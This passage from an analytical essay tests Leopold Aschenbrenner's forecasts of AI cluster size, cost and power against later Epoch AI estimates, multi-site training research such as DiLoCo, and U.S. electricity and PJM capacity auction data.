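Completion dates tend to slip as well. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (November 2025) forecast that five American sites would pass 1 GW of facility power between January and July 2026. Going by Epoch's later estimates and its usual allowance for cooling, New Carlisle was about two months late, and Colossus 2 and Abilene were each about four months late. Meta's Prometheus in Ohio and Microsoft's site near Atlanta still haven't reached 1 GW. Epoch's dates for record sites are accurate only to within about three months, so some of the apparent delay may be noise. Its forecast of 1.4 million H100-equivalents for Colossus 2 was nearly right.

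Fairwater Wisconsin has slipped further. Epoch AI's *Microsoft's Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles* (2025) projected that it would draw 3.3 GW by late 2027. Microsoft has since changed its plan for the northern part of the site to nine buildings, and Epoch now expects completion in May 2028, with somewhat less power.

Aschenbrenner's forecast for 2028 could still come true if Meta built Hyperion to the 5 GW it has announced. With chips as efficient as those Epoch AI assumes for the first phase, that would be roughly 9 to 11 million H100-equivalents, depending on how much power goes to cooling. But Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* finds no concrete evidence yet for 5 GW at this site alone, and projects 1,632 MW of IT power there in early 2028. A company could also start a new site. SpaceX took only sixteen months from clearing land at Colossus 2 to running a million H100-equivalents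 there, so a site begun in the first half of 2027 could be working by the end of 2028. To reach 10 million, it would have to be about seven times the size of Colossus 2.

### Watts per chip

The table shows why power has fallen behind chips. It gives each site's power per H100-equivalent, first for IT power alone and then with Epoch's usual allowance for cooling and losses.

| Site | IT watts per H100-equivalent | Facility watts per H100-equivalent |
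|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, now | 1,270 | about 1,520 |
| Colossus 2, now | 845 | about 1,180 |
| Stargate Abilene, now | 810 | about 1,130 |
| Fairwater Wisconsin, 2028 | 500 | about 600 |
| Hyperion, 2028 | 390 | about 470 |
| Stargate New Mexico, 2028 | 340 | about 480 |

Aschenbrenner's figure of 1,000 watts was a little too low for 2026 but looks twice as high as it should be for 2028. He expected only limited further gains in computing per watt, because AI chips were already highly specialised and manufacturing improves slowly. But IT power per H100-equivalent at the leading sites fell from about 1,390 watts at Colossus 1 in September 2024 to 845 at Colossus 2, and Epoch projects a further drop of more than half by 2028. New Carlisle uses much more because it has Amazon's Trainium2 chips.

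The 2028 figures depend on forecasts of which chips will be installed as well as which buildings will be built. Epoch cut its Cedar Rapids figure when it changed its assumption from a site full of Rubin chips, Nvidia's next generation, to a roughly even mixture of Rubin and the older B300. H100-equivalents measure only peak calculation speed. Pilz and colleagues warn that theoretical performance doesn't always translate into usefulness for large training runs, so a site with five million H100-equivalents of newer chips may not train a model five times as fast as a million H100s would.

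### The trillion-dollar cluster and the 100 GW cluster

The three numbers in Aschenbrenner's 2030 row, 100 million H100-equivalents, 100 GW and $1 trillion or more, don't fit together.

Epoch puts the cost of a gigawatt of IT power at $38 billion, with $26 billion for servers and networking and $12 billion for land, buildings and utility connections. The cost per gigawatt of facility power is about $30 billion, because some of that power goes to cooling instead of servers. At that price, a 100 GW cluster would cost about $3 trillion, and $1 trillion would buy about 33 GW. Running all year, a 33 GW cluster would use about 7 percent of American electricity, compared with the fifth that Aschenbrenner's essay gives for a trillion-dollar cluster.

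The mismatch comes from assuming that computing per dollar grows 35 percent a year while each H100-equivalent continues to need one kilowatt. These assumptions imply that the cost of a gigawatt of data center falls from $50 billion in 2022 to $10 billion in 2030. But Epoch finds that the price of AI chips per watt has barely changed. Computing has become cheaper mainly because chips do more of it per watt, so power per H100-equivalent should fall as computing gets cheaper.

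Epoch uses the same price per watt for every site, so its site costs are not independent evidence of the cost per gigawatt. The Next Web's *Meta's $200 billion Hyperion data centre in Louisiana is the most expensive* puts the projected cost of that campus above $200 billion, which would be $40 billion per gigawatt if Meta builds all 5 GW. SemiAnalysis estimated that Microsoft had contracted more than 10 GW, equivalent to about $300 billion in commitments, or $30 billion per gigawatt. These figures are not directly comparable, since Meta's total may include power plants and Microsoft's mixes leases with construction and power purchases, but both are far above $10 billion per gigawatt.

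The chip count and cost in the 2030 row are consistent with each other. Stargate New Mexico should need about 480 watts of facility power per H100-equivalent in 2028. If efficiency keeps improving by a factor of 1.34 a year, that would fall to about 270 watts by 2030. A cluster of 100 million H100-equivalents would then use about 27 GW and cost about $800 billion. So a trillion dollars might well buy the computing power Aschenbrenner forecast, with between a quarter and a third of the electricity he expected it to need.

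He answers that companies would turn any gain in efficiency into more computing, which may be right while power is cheap compared with chips. But if the price per watt stays flat, a cluster using the same 100 GW would cost $3 trillion, about three times the limit he suggests.

Pilz and colleagues extended their trends to June 2030 and got a much smaller system, with two million chips, $200 billion of hardware and a power demand of 9 GW. It would have about a hundred times the performance of Colossus in March 2025. Colossus had 200,000 H100-class chips, so the 2030 system would be equivalent to about 20 million H100s. They expected the chips and the money to be available and thought power would be the main constraint, since 9 GW at one site is more than any existing industrial facility uses.

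That projection now looks low. At its growth rate, the largest system would have about one million H100-equivalents today, but Colossus 2 has nearly 50% more. Extrapolating from Colossus 2 with Epoch's newer doubling times gives a far bigger cluster, though that extends about two years of data by another three and a half. A third approach applies the same doubling times starting from the largest 2028 projects, which allows for the pause in 2027.

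| Estimate for 2030 | H100-equivalents | Power | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | 100 million | 100 GW | $1 trillion or more |
| Pilz and colleagues, June | about 20 million | 9 GW | $200 billion, hardware only |
| Recent trend from Colossus 2, June | about 94 million | about 23 GW (IT) | about $870 billion |
| Recent trend from the 2028 projects, June | about 31 million | about 13 GW (IT) | about $490 billion |

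The last row seems the most reasonable guess, because it relies on construction Epoch can see for the next two years and on the trend only after that. By that estimate, the largest site in mid-2030 would cost half a trillion dollars, about ten times as much as Colossus 2. Aschenbrenner's chip and dollar figures are still possible, but only if companies soon break ground on sites much larger than any Epoch tracks. None of the estimates comes near 100 GW.

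### Total spending and whether the money will last

Aschenbrenner forecast that the world would invest about $500 billion in AI in 2026. Rough checks put the actual figure in the same range. Epoch AI calculates that American investment in data centers, computing hardware and networking came to 1.4 percent of GDP in the first quarter. With GDP at roughly $31 trillion, that is an annual rate of about $440 billion. This figure includes some computing that is not for AI, but it leaves out investment in other countries and any growth later in the year.

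Chip production gives a higher number. Each B300 at Colossus 2 uses about 2.3 kilowatts of IT power, so installing the 6.89 million that the Institute for Progress expects the United States to produce in 2026 would require nearly 16 GW and cost about $600 billion at Epoch's price. Some of those chips will go into existing buildings or won't be running until 2027, so $500 billion still looks about right, or perhaps slightly low. The same production equals about 17 million H100-equivalents, which barely fits the "10s of millions" in his table.

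He defended such sums by pointing to precedents. The Manhattan and Apollo programs each reached about 0.4 percent of GDP at their peak, and American computing investment is already more than three times that share. The trillion dollars a year that he expected by 2027 would be about 3 percent. His largest precedent is the British railway boom of the 1840s, in which private investors spent about 40 percent of a year's GDP over a decade, or about $11 trillion at the scale of the American economy today. The boom is a fair precedent for investing $1 trillion a year, but a much weaker one for the roughly $8 trillion that his table reaches in 2030. Because investment doubles every year in the table, the total from 2024 to 2030 is about $16 trillion.

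Large technology companies paid for the first part of the buildout from their own earnings, but that is coming to an end. In June, Epoch calculated that the combined capex of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. After that, they can increase capex only as fast as their earnings grow, unless they borrow, sell shares, spend savings or let someone else own the buildings. Meta has already given up ownership of the buildings at Hyperion, through a $27 billion Wall Street deal that keeps the debt off its balance sheet, according to The Next Web.

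AI developers can get very large clusters without paying for them up front. Anthropic uses all of New Carlisle, which Amazon owns, and in May 2026 it signed for the full capacity of the Memphis site that Epoch AI lists as *Colossus 1*, which SpaceX built for its own models. Epoch concluded in its August study of Anthropic that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth in computing power. That seems right for the sites due in 2027 and 2028, most of which already have an owner and a customer. But the owners depend on payments from a few young companies. SemiAnalysis notes that OpenAI alone accounts for $250 billion of Microsoft's contracts, or about 7 GW.

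Money could become the tighter limit for the clusters after those. Colossus 2 cost about a tenth of what the world will spend on AI this year, and Aschenbrenner's trillion-dollar cluster would take about an eighth of the $8 trillion in spending he forecasts for 2030. At those shares, even a $490 billion cluster would require total spending of $4–5 trillion a year, eight to ten times the 2026 level. A company could build one at a lower level of total spending by putting more of its money into a single site, but it would have to take chips away from serving customers, whose revenue lenders are counting on.

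## Whether one training run needs one site

Aschenbrenner left open how far developers can spread a training run over several sites, which affects where they can look for power. According to Situational Awareness, people in San Francisco were already asking in 2024 where to find 10 GW. If a training run needs one site, a company has to bring a small state's worth of electricity to one campus, and countries that offer huge sites with plenty of power, such as the Gulf monarchies, have an advantage. If ten 1 GW sites work as well, the company needs the same total electricity but can put each site wherever an American grid or gas pipeline has spare capacity.

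Spreading a training run across several sites would help a company avoid foreign sites, but it would not make a foreign site safer. The methods developers use over long distances keep a complete copy of the model at each site, so a run that included one campus in the Gulf would put the full weights there.

### Why distance is a problem

At each step of training a model, the chips divide up a batch of text, and each one works out from its share how the model's parameters, or weights, should change. These proposed changes are called the gradient. The chips then average their gradients, make the same update and start the next step together, which engineers call synchronous training. Mark Russinovich, the chief technology officer of Microsoft's cloud business, explains in the company's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* that one slow part holds up the whole job because the other chips sit idle until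 it finishes.

Inside a building, developers split the model as well as the training text among chips, and splitting the model requires the chips to exchange intermediate results many times per step. Between sites, they usually use data parallelism, in which each site trains its own copy of the model on different text and the sites exchange gradients once per step.

Distance between sites adds delay, since a signal takes about 5 microseconds to travel a kilometre of optical fiber. Distance also makes network capacity expensive, and training across sites needs a lot of it because the gradient the sites exchange is as large as the model.

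Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* provides numbers for a worked example. The model has 72 trillion parameters, 36 times as many as Llama 4 Behemoth, the largest model whose training details were known when Epoch wrote. It trains for 100 days on 2,000 trillion tokens (fragments of words). Suppose two campuses 1,000 km apart share the work equally.

1. Each update consists of 72 trillion numbers of 16 bits, or about 1.15 petabits (a petabit is a thousand trillion bits).
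2. With 1.1 billion tokens per step, the run takes about 1.8 million steps. A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so each step lasts 4.8 seconds.
3. If the exchange may add no more than 5 percent to the run, it has to finish in 240 milliseconds. The fiber delay uses 5 of those.
4. Sending 1.15 petabits in 235 milliseconds takes a link of about 4.9 petabits per second in each direction.

That is about 25 times the capacity of MAREA, a cable under the Atlantic. But a pair of modern fibers carries 51 terabits per second, so 96 pairs would be enough, and a single cable can hold more than 96.

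The least certain number is the 1.1 billion tokens per step. Larger batches leave more time between exchanges, but beyond some size the extra text barely improves the update. Epoch extrapolated that limit from research on much smaller runs. The Chinese company DeepSeek used at most 63 million tokens per step for its V3 model. With batches that small, the steps in the example would last 0.27 seconds and the link would need more than 130 petabits per second. DeepSeek trained on far less text, and the usable batch seems to grow with roughly the square root of the amount of text. Epoch's number is therefore plausible, but nobody has published a run that tests it.

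### A 10 GW run over 23 sites

Epoch used this model to test whether 23 sites could share a 10 GW training run. It put each site near a gas power plant in the eastern half of the United States that had between 300 and 800 MW to spare for most of the year, and connected the sites with a 4,800 km ring of fiber. A signal takes 24 milliseconds to circle the ring. With links of 6 petabits per second, each exchange of gradients would take about 220 milliseconds, which would add at most five days to a run that would take 100 days at one site. The delay could be shorter, because the sites can start exchanging parts of the gradient before they finish computing the rest.

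The network would cost about $410 million, with $290 million for laying fiber and the rest for switches. This is under 1 percent of Epoch's $90 billion estimate for building the data centers, and the servers would cost another $150 billion. Real networks may cost much more. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis says in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* that Microsoft alone has signed deals worth more than $10 billion with fiber companies to connect its data centers. Those deals probably cover much more than one training network, but even $10 billion would add only about 4 percent to the cost of Epoch's cluster.

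So the penalty in time and money looks small, but the practical problems are harder to estimate. Epoch doubts that these particular plants would make so much capacity available, and uses them only as a sign that there is power nearby. Many of them run mainly when demand peaks, which is when a data center next door would have to cut back. Long links add points of failure, and the company would need permits in many states. A new training method might also need so much more communication that only a large single campus could use it.

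Utilities may prefer several smaller customers to one huge one that could go bankrupt. Epoch expects companies to build the largest single sites they can and to spread a run across several sites only when they have no other option, which it thinks will happen at around 10 GW. Each site would then have between a few hundred megawatts and a few gigawatts.

### Exchanging less

Epoch's design assumes that the sites exchange a full gradient at every step. Researchers have been working on ways to avoid this, the simplest of which is compression. Sending each number in 4 bits instead of 16 cuts the traffic to a quarter but introduces rounding errors.

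Exchanging updates less often reduces traffic more. In DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication), a method that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps without contacting the others. The sites then average their parameter changes and use the result to update a shared model. Doing this every 24 steps instead of every step cuts total traffic 24-fold. But the copies drift apart between exchanges, and averaging them loses some quality. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) treats this loss as the method's central limitation.

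*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes Google's latest version, which also removes the waiting. The researchers divide the model into 24 pieces, and at each step the sites exchange one piece while their chips keep computing. A central program merges the versions of that piece from whichever sites have sent one, giving more weight to sites that have processed more text. A site that breaks down catches up later. In the two-campus example, each step would send 48 terabits over 4.8 seconds, so the link would need only 10 terabits per second, a fifth of one fiber pair.

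Google compared this method, with eight separate groups of chips, to standard synchronous training. These are average benchmark scores from runs without simulated hardware failures:

| Model | Tests | Standard training | Decoupled DiLoCo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens | Text | 70.1 | 69.8 |
| | Images | 58.7 | 58.8 |
| 2.8 billion active parameters, 170 billion tokens | Text | 68.4 | 67.9 |
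| | Images | 54.9 | 55.1 |

The second model is a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. The researchers attribute the small differences to noise, which seems right for the averages. But the mixture-of-experts model scored 4 to 5 points lower on one image-captioning test, both with and without simulated failures, which looks less like chance. The researchers report benchmark scores here instead of the training loss (the model's error in predicting text), though the training loss would show small drops in quality more clearly.

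The main reason for doubt is that the largest model in these tests had 9 billion parameters, while the one in Epoch's example uses 4 trillion for each token. Google's researchers found that the method does better relative to standard training as models grow, but that trend would have to continue to models more than 400 times larger.

There is less doubt that the method works over long distances. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions, using links of only 2 to 5 gigabits per second, more than 20 times faster than standard synchronous training would have been over the same links. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) goes further by letting the sites' copies of the model differ slightly even after an exchange. This kept the chips busier, and the models learned about as well as with ordinary DiLoCo, or slightly less well.

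Companies may adopt these methods for reliability before they need them for power. In a simulation with 1.2 million chips, each failing once a year on average, standard training did useful work only 58 percent of the time, even when it could continue with fewer chips after a failure. Splitting the chips into eight independent groups raised this to 88 percent. Clusters of that size already exist, so a company might want to divide a run even within one campus. Moving some of the groups elsewhere would then be much easier.

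Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across sites than training on text. In much of the work, copies of the model attempt problems without needing to communicate with each other. They send back their answers and scores, which are tiny compared with a gradient, and occasionally receive the updated model. In asynchronous versions, they keep using a slightly old model until the new one arrives. One fiber pair could send even the 72-trillion-parameter model in about 23 seconds. Reinforcement learning already uses much of American developers' computing power, so a large part of their work is suited to distant sites.

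### What Google and Microsoft have done

Google has trained its leading models across several data centers since 2023. *Gemini* (2023), its report on the first Gemini models, states that the company trained the largest one synchronously on groups of chips in different data centers, splitting the model among the chips in each group and the text among the groups. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes the same approach with several groups, or pods, of 8,960 chips each.

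*Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Gemini 2.5 run made useful progress 93 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for the smaller run behind Gemini 1.0. That is a good result for a run in which hardware failed several times an hour. But the figure reflects time lost to failures, so it is weak evidence of how much efficiency a run loses when its sites are far apart.

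The data centers may also have been close together, though Google has not published the distance. Epoch AI guesses that Gemini 2.5 used between two and 20 pods in two to four neighbouring buildings, possibly on one campus in Ohio, and drew around 40 MW. If so, the run was multi-site only in a narrow sense, and far too small to have had trouble finding power. In May 2025, according to Epoch, Nvidia trained a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centers 1,000 km apart, which is a better test of distance. Google Cloud now advertises a network that can join more than a million of its chips at several sites into one training cluster, but names no run that has used it.

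Microsoft has built its network for long distances from the start. Its Fairwater campus near Atlanta opened in October 2025 with a dedicated fiber link to the Wisconsin campus, several states away. Microsoft says it has deployed 120,000 miles of fiber for this network and that the sites will work on the same training job. It chose a distant second site for land and power. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) argues that large training jobs are quickly outgrowing the power and space of any single facility.

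This is decent evidence that a company with a lot of money at stake expects to need multi-site training, but weaker evidence that anyone is doing it at scale. Neither of Microsoft's accounts gives the link's capacity or names a model trained over it, and Russinovich said at the time that nobody had really run into the problem yet.

### Whether anyone needs to spread a run yet

In November 2025, Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* argued that companies probably would not have to split a training run across sites for another two years. The estimate starts from xAI's Grok 4, which trained on about 100,000 H100-equivalents, and assumes that the computation in the largest runs grows fivefold a year. The largest run in late 2027 would then need about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, and Epoch expected the Fairwater Wisconsin data center alone to have twice that.

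The argument still holds for now. On the same trend, the largest run today would need about 570,000 H100-equivalents, and both Colossus 2 and Abilene have more. Capacity looks tighter in late 2027, given the delay at Fairwater Wisconsin and the pause in growth that Epoch expects. A company that wanted 2.5 million H100-equivalents on schedule might have to combine two sites for a few months or train on a smaller cluster for longer. If the largest cluster needs 13 GW or more by 2030, spreading a run across sites looks much more likely.

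The final training run also uses a small share of a developer's computing power. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that 9.6 percent of it went to the final runs of all the models it released. The share was 12.3 percent at Z.ai and 22.6 percent at MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese companies. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. Final runs keep chips busier than experiments do, so their share of the actual computation is probably somewhat higher than their share of spending.

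A training run that uses a small share of a year's spending can still require a big cluster, because it lasts only part of the year. If a company spent a tenth of its annual research budget on a single 100-day run, that run would occupy more than a third of its research chips for those 100 days.

The same share gives a rough idea of how large a run OpenAI could afford now. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's computing commitments for 2026 at about $50 billion. At $2 per H100-hour, a tenth of that would pay for about a million H100s for 100 days, which is roughly what Abilene holds. This estimate could be too high, because the tenth is a share of research spending alone, or too low, because newer chips do more computing per dollar.

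Most AI computing other than the largest training runs can already go wherever there is power. An experiment usually needs far fewer chips than a final run, and copies of a finished model can serve users from many places at once. If companies couldn't find 10 GW in one spot, and multi-site training turned out to work badly, the largest single run would be smaller, but they could still use the same total power for research and customers at a dozen medium-sized sites.

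## How much electricity the forecast needs and how much has been added

Splitting a training run among several sites changes where a company needs power, but it doesn't reduce the total. In his table of worldwide AI investment, Aschenbrenner estimates the power use of all AI chips in the world, including those that serve customers, as a percentage of American electricity production: 1 to 2 percent in 2024, 5 percent in 2026, 20 percent in 2028 and 100 percent in 2030. Situational Awareness notes that not all of this power use would be in the United States and that the comparison is only for scale, so the figures are an upper limit on what the American grid would have to supply.

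### Five percent in 2026

EIA estimates that American power plants, including those that factories run for themselves, will generate 4,539 TWh in 2026. Five percent of that is 227 TWh, equal to a constant load of about 26 GW. The same calculation gives about 104 GW for 2028 and 518 GW for 2030.

Epoch AI estimated actual use from chip sales. It multiplied the number of each type of chip sold by its rated power, then by 2.5 to cover servers, networking, cooling and other overhead. By this estimate, all the AI chips that the main manufacturers had sold by the end of 2025 would draw about 30 GW if they ran at full power at once. At typical use of 60 to 80 percent, they would draw 18 to 24 GW, and companies have installed many more chips since. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, puts the world total in mid-2026 at tens of gigawatts, comparable to New York State's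 peak demand.

According to Tom's Hardware's *AI servers will consume more power than conventional data center hardware*, the research firm Gartner expects AI servers to use 175 TWh worldwide in 2026, up from 95 TWh in 2025. The 2026 figure averages 20 GW, or about 25 GW after adding a quarter for cooling and losses.

Aschenbrenner's 5 percent looks about right for the world. The American share is smaller. Ostrovsky says AI accounts for only a few percent of the country's electricity use, compared with 12 percent for air conditioning. Reaching the 2028 figure would take two more doublings, and Gartner expects growth to slow well before then. It forecasts 258 TWh for 2027, up 47 percent, after a rise of 84 percent this year.

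### What the country uses

CNA reports the consumption figures from the same November outlook. Consumption is lower than generation mainly because power lines lose some electricity.

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | 4,425 TWh | 4,539 TWh | 4,595 TWh |
| Consumption | 4,216 TWh | 4,306 TWh | 4,370 TWh |
| Rise in consumption | | 90 TWh (2.1%) | 64 TWh (1.5%) |
| The rise as a constant load | | about 10 GW | about 7 GW |

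Data centers can account for only part of the 10 GW. Utilities count them as commercial customers, and EIA expects commercial sales to rise by 54 TWh in 2026, equivalent to a constant load of about 6 GW. It expects sales to homes to rise by 27 TWh, partly because the summer was hot. Data centers could have added more than 6 GW if other businesses used less electricity, or if many data centers generated their own, which sales figures don't include.

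Aschenbrenner wrote that American electricity generation would have to grow by "10s of percent" before the end of the decade. It will have risen 5.3 percent between 2024 and 2026, about as much as in the whole decade before he wrote. He was right that utilities, which had raised their five-year growth forecast only from 2.6 to 4.7 percent, were "barely pricing in what's coming". But the rise from 2024 to 2027 comes to only 6.6 percent, so generation would have to grow 4 percent a year for the three years after that to be 20 percent above its 2024 level by 2030.

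A slow start doesn't rule out the forecast. AI's electricity use is small but has been doubling about every year, and when a quantity keeps doubling, most of its growth comes at the end.

### New power plants

The construction figures look much stronger than the generation figures, and they seem more than enough to cover a 10 GW rise in consumption. EIA's *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026) reports that developers added 53 GW in 2025, the most since 2002, and as of February planned to add 86 GW in 2026.

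But capacity is the most a plant can produce at any moment, and most of the new plants produce far less than that on average. The ratio of average output to capacity is the capacity factor. SUN DAY Campaign (2026), a group that promotes renewable energy, quotes EIA's capacity factors for 2024 as 23.2 percent for large solar plants, 34.3 percent for wind and 90.8 percent for nuclear. Batteries only store what other plants generate. Multiplying the additions by these factors gives the constant load they could supply over a year:

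| | Added in 2025 | Planned for 2026 (in February) | Latest estimate for 2026 | Average output of the latest estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | 27 GW | 43 GW | 31 GW | 7 GW |
| Wind | under 6 GW | 12 GW | 10 GW | 3 GW |
| Batteries | 15 GW | 24 GW | 22 GW | none |
| Natural gas | a few GW | 6 GW | about 5 GW | up to 5 GW |

The solar and wind estimates come from the capacity totals in EIA's November outlook. The battery figure adds the 8.3 GW that EIA counted in the first half of the year to the 14 GW that operators planned for the second, so it could still fall. The gas figure, 5.3 GW, is the net growth in the year to August, from UA.News' *US renewables could overtake gas in installed capacity in 2027*.

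New solar and wind plants will therefore supply a little over 10 GW on average, almost exactly matching the rise in consumption. That leaves little for AI's electricity use to keep doubling. Plant closures also reduce supply. EIA's *Retirement delays of U.S. electric generating capacity may continue in 2026* (2026) reports nearly 11 GW of planned retirements this year, mostly coal, although owners keep postponing them. Coal capacity fell by only 2.7 GW in the year to August.

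Demand in many places peaks in the evening, when solar output is fading. The 31 GW of new solar supplies very little by itself at that time, while 22 GW of batteries can run at full power for a few hours. EIA's *The share of solar generation with co-located battery storage is increasing* (2026) finds that developers increasingly build solar and batteries together, which should help meet the evening peak.

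It helps a data center much less, because a data center runs all night. Supplying a constant 1 GW from solar takes about 4.3 GW of panels. If the panels produce for eight hours a day, batteries have to cover the other sixteen, which takes 16 GWh of storage, or 4 GW of four-hour batteries. All the 2026 additions of solar and batteries would run about 5 to 7 GW of data centers through an average day, with no reserve for a cloudy week.

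Existing gas plants could generate much more electricity than they do. Gas supplies about 40 percent of American electricity, an average of roughly 207 GW, which is about two-fifths of the 518 GW or so that the gas fleet should total by next September. Some of the remaining capacity is unavailable because plants need repairs, but much of it sits idle when demand is low, such as at night. The country is much shorter of capacity at peak times than of energy over the year. Ostrovsky cites an estimate that the grid could take 76 GW more load if data centers cut their annual consumption by a quarter of one percent by partly shutting down at peak times. He adds that data centers would already be doing this if it were easy.

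### The shortfall in PJM's auction

The clearest official evidence of a shortage comes from PJM, which runs the grid for 67 million people in 13 states and Washington, D.C., including the cluster of data centers in northern Virginia. PJM holds auctions in which it pays power plants to be available in a later year. It also pays customers who promise to cut their use when the grid is under strain.

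In July 2026, PJM held the auction for the year starting in June 2028. According to its *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026), PJM bought 138,318 MW in the auction, and utilities that arrange their own supply added 10,864 MW. The total of 149,182 MW was 6,831 MW short of the 156,013 MW requirement. PJM sets the requirement so that it should run out of power on no more than one day in ten years.

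These are accredited megawatts, meaning PJM has reduced each plant's full capacity to what it is likely to deliver when the grid is most at risk. The average is about 78 percent of full capacity. Solar will supply about 8 percent of the country's electricity this year but makes up 1 percent of PJM's accredited supply. PJM also has less solar than Texas or California.

PJM still expects reserves of 14.7 percent above the forecast peak, against a target of 20 percent, so the shortfall doesn't mean that it expects blackouts. PJM (2026) describes the consequence as slimmer reserves and more risk. The previous auction also fell short, by about 6,500 MW, and these are the first two auctions in PJM's history in which the whole grid missed its requirement. The Spokesman-Review's *Biggest U.S. grid to launch emergency power auction for AI boom* compares the gap to seven nuclear reactors. The gap is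 also about what two and a half campuses the size of Microsoft's in Wisconsin will need.

Higher prices have attracted little new supply. PJM's capacity price rose from $28.92 per megawatt per day for 2024/25 to $325 for 2028/29, the most its price cap allows, but at that price it got only 525 MW from new plants and upgrades to old ones. The grid's independent market monitor attributes nearly half of the $63.6 billion cost of the last four auctions to data centers (Howland, 2026, *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs*).

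Recent data center growth explains only part of the gap. The requirement rose by 3,613 MW from the previous auction, but only about a third of that came from a higher demand forecast, mostly for large new customers. The rest came from PJM giving its average plant slightly more credit, which raises both the requirement and the measured supply. PJM's supply, counted at full size, has also shrunk, from 214 GW for 2021/22 to 202 GW for 2028/29. Power plants account for about 5 GW of that drop, and imports and customers' promises to cut their use account for the rest.

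Some analysts blame the shortfall on the price cap, which PJM agreed with the governors of its states to protect consumers. One told Utility Dive that PJM is heading for an "intervention doom loop", in which each fix requires another. The cap's immediate effect was small. PJM turned down at most 1,277 MW of the 139,595 MW that owners offered, which is less than a fifth of the shortfall. The cap could matter more by discouraging plants that nobody has proposed yet, and PJM acknowledges that the cap can reduce investment.

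The timing also makes it hard to tell how supply responds to price. PJM normally holds these auctions more than three years ahead, but this one came 23 months before the power was due, and developers can rarely permit, equip and connect a big new plant that fast. The auction is good evidence of a PJM shortage in 2028 but much weaker evidence of one in 2030.

### Forecasts for 2030

Three research bodies publish the forecasts that most others build on. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a federal research center, estimated in 2024 that American data centers would use 325 to 580 TWh in 2028, up from 176 TWh in 2023. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, expected in 2025 that their use would grow by about 240 TWh from 2024 to 2030, to roughly 420 TWh. EPRI, a research institute that utilities fund, estimated in the 2024 edition of its forecast that they would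 use 4.6 to 9.1 percent of American electricity in 2030.

Other forecasts are higher. Inzonex's *Data-centre electricity* (2026), a compilation of published estimates, has an American reference case of 649 TWh for 2030, with a range of 521 to 843. The most aggressive of the three scenarios in *The AI Power Surge*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, adds 83.7 GW to the grid by 2030. McGeady (2025) has a central forecast of 84 GW for AI alone, up from 4 GW in 2024. Ostrovsky says American AI data centers could reach 100 GW by 2030 if the trend continues.

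| Forecast | What it covers | Electricity in the year | Average load |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPRI (2024 edition) | US data centers, 2030 | about 200–400 TWh | 22–46 GW |
| IEA (2025) | US data centers, 2030 | about 420 TWh | 48 GW |
| Lawrence Berkeley (2024) | US data centers, 2028 | 325–580 TWh | 37–66 GW |
| Inzonex | US data centers, 2030 | 521–843 TWh | 59–96 GW |
| McGeady, at 60–80% use | US AI data centers, 2030 | 440–590 TWh | 50–67 GW |
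| Ostrovsky, at 60–80% use | US AI data centers, 2030 | 530–700 TWh | 60–80 GW |
| Aschenbrenner | AI worldwide, 2030 | about 4,500 TWh | about 518 GW |

Much of the disagreement disappears when forecasts in gigawatts of capacity and forecasts in terawatt-hours are converted to the same units. The Berkeley laboratory's report converts its 325 to 580 TWh to 74 to 132 GW of capacity by assuming that data centers draw half of their maximum power on average. McGeady's 84 GW is close to Berkeley's 580 TWh if data centers run at 60 to 80 percent of capacity, though McGeady's figure covers only AI.

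The remaining differences come mostly from method. Mytton, in *AI data center energy in 2026*, compares the three main approaches. The Berkeley laboratory counts equipment shipments and makes assumptions about how hard the machines run and how much energy goes to cooling, so its results depend heavily on how many AI chips it expects manufacturers to ship. The IEA extends that method to the whole world, which makes it more useful for estimating global totals than for finding where a grid will be under strain. EPRI's 2024 edition applied growth rates of 3.7 to 15 percent a year to existing consumption. Its 2026 update starts from existing and announced construction projects, with assumptions about how many of them developers will finish.

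Each method has a typical error. Counting shipments misses a boom that has only just begun. The IEA raised its world forecast for 2030 only from 945 to 950 TWh between its 2025 and 2026 editions, while Gartner expects more than 1,200 TWh. Counting announcements includes projects that will never be built. Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use* makes a similar point about S&P's estimates, which start from installed capacity and so depend on a guess about how much of it is in use.

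Aschenbrenner's figure is much higher than any in the table. Even if only half of his 2030 load fell on the American grid, that half would be more than two and a half times the top of the highest range. He derives the figure from $8 trillion a year of investment rather than forecasting electricity demand in the usual way, so doubts about the investment apply to the power figure too.

### A shortage, or inflated forecasts

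Electricity consumption is growing at about 2 percent a year. People who think power is the binding constraint and people who think the forecasts are a bubble can both cite that figure as evidence.

On the first view, consumption is low because companies can't get more electricity. A shortage would then look like slow growth along with high prices and customers trying to get around the grid, and all of this is happening in PJM's territory. AI companies short of grid connections have turned to gas turbines on their own sites, according to Ostrovsky, and Gartner's Linglan Wang says power availability now constrains AI capacity. Policy is also holding consumption down in Texas, which announced a pause on new data center development in August. Oil & Gas Watch's *AI demand expected to drive U.S. power use to record highs* (2026) reports that EIA cut its Texas forecast for 2027 as a result. McGeady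 says neither more efficient models nor training spread over several sites is likely to reverse the growth in demand, because large amounts of capital keep coming in.

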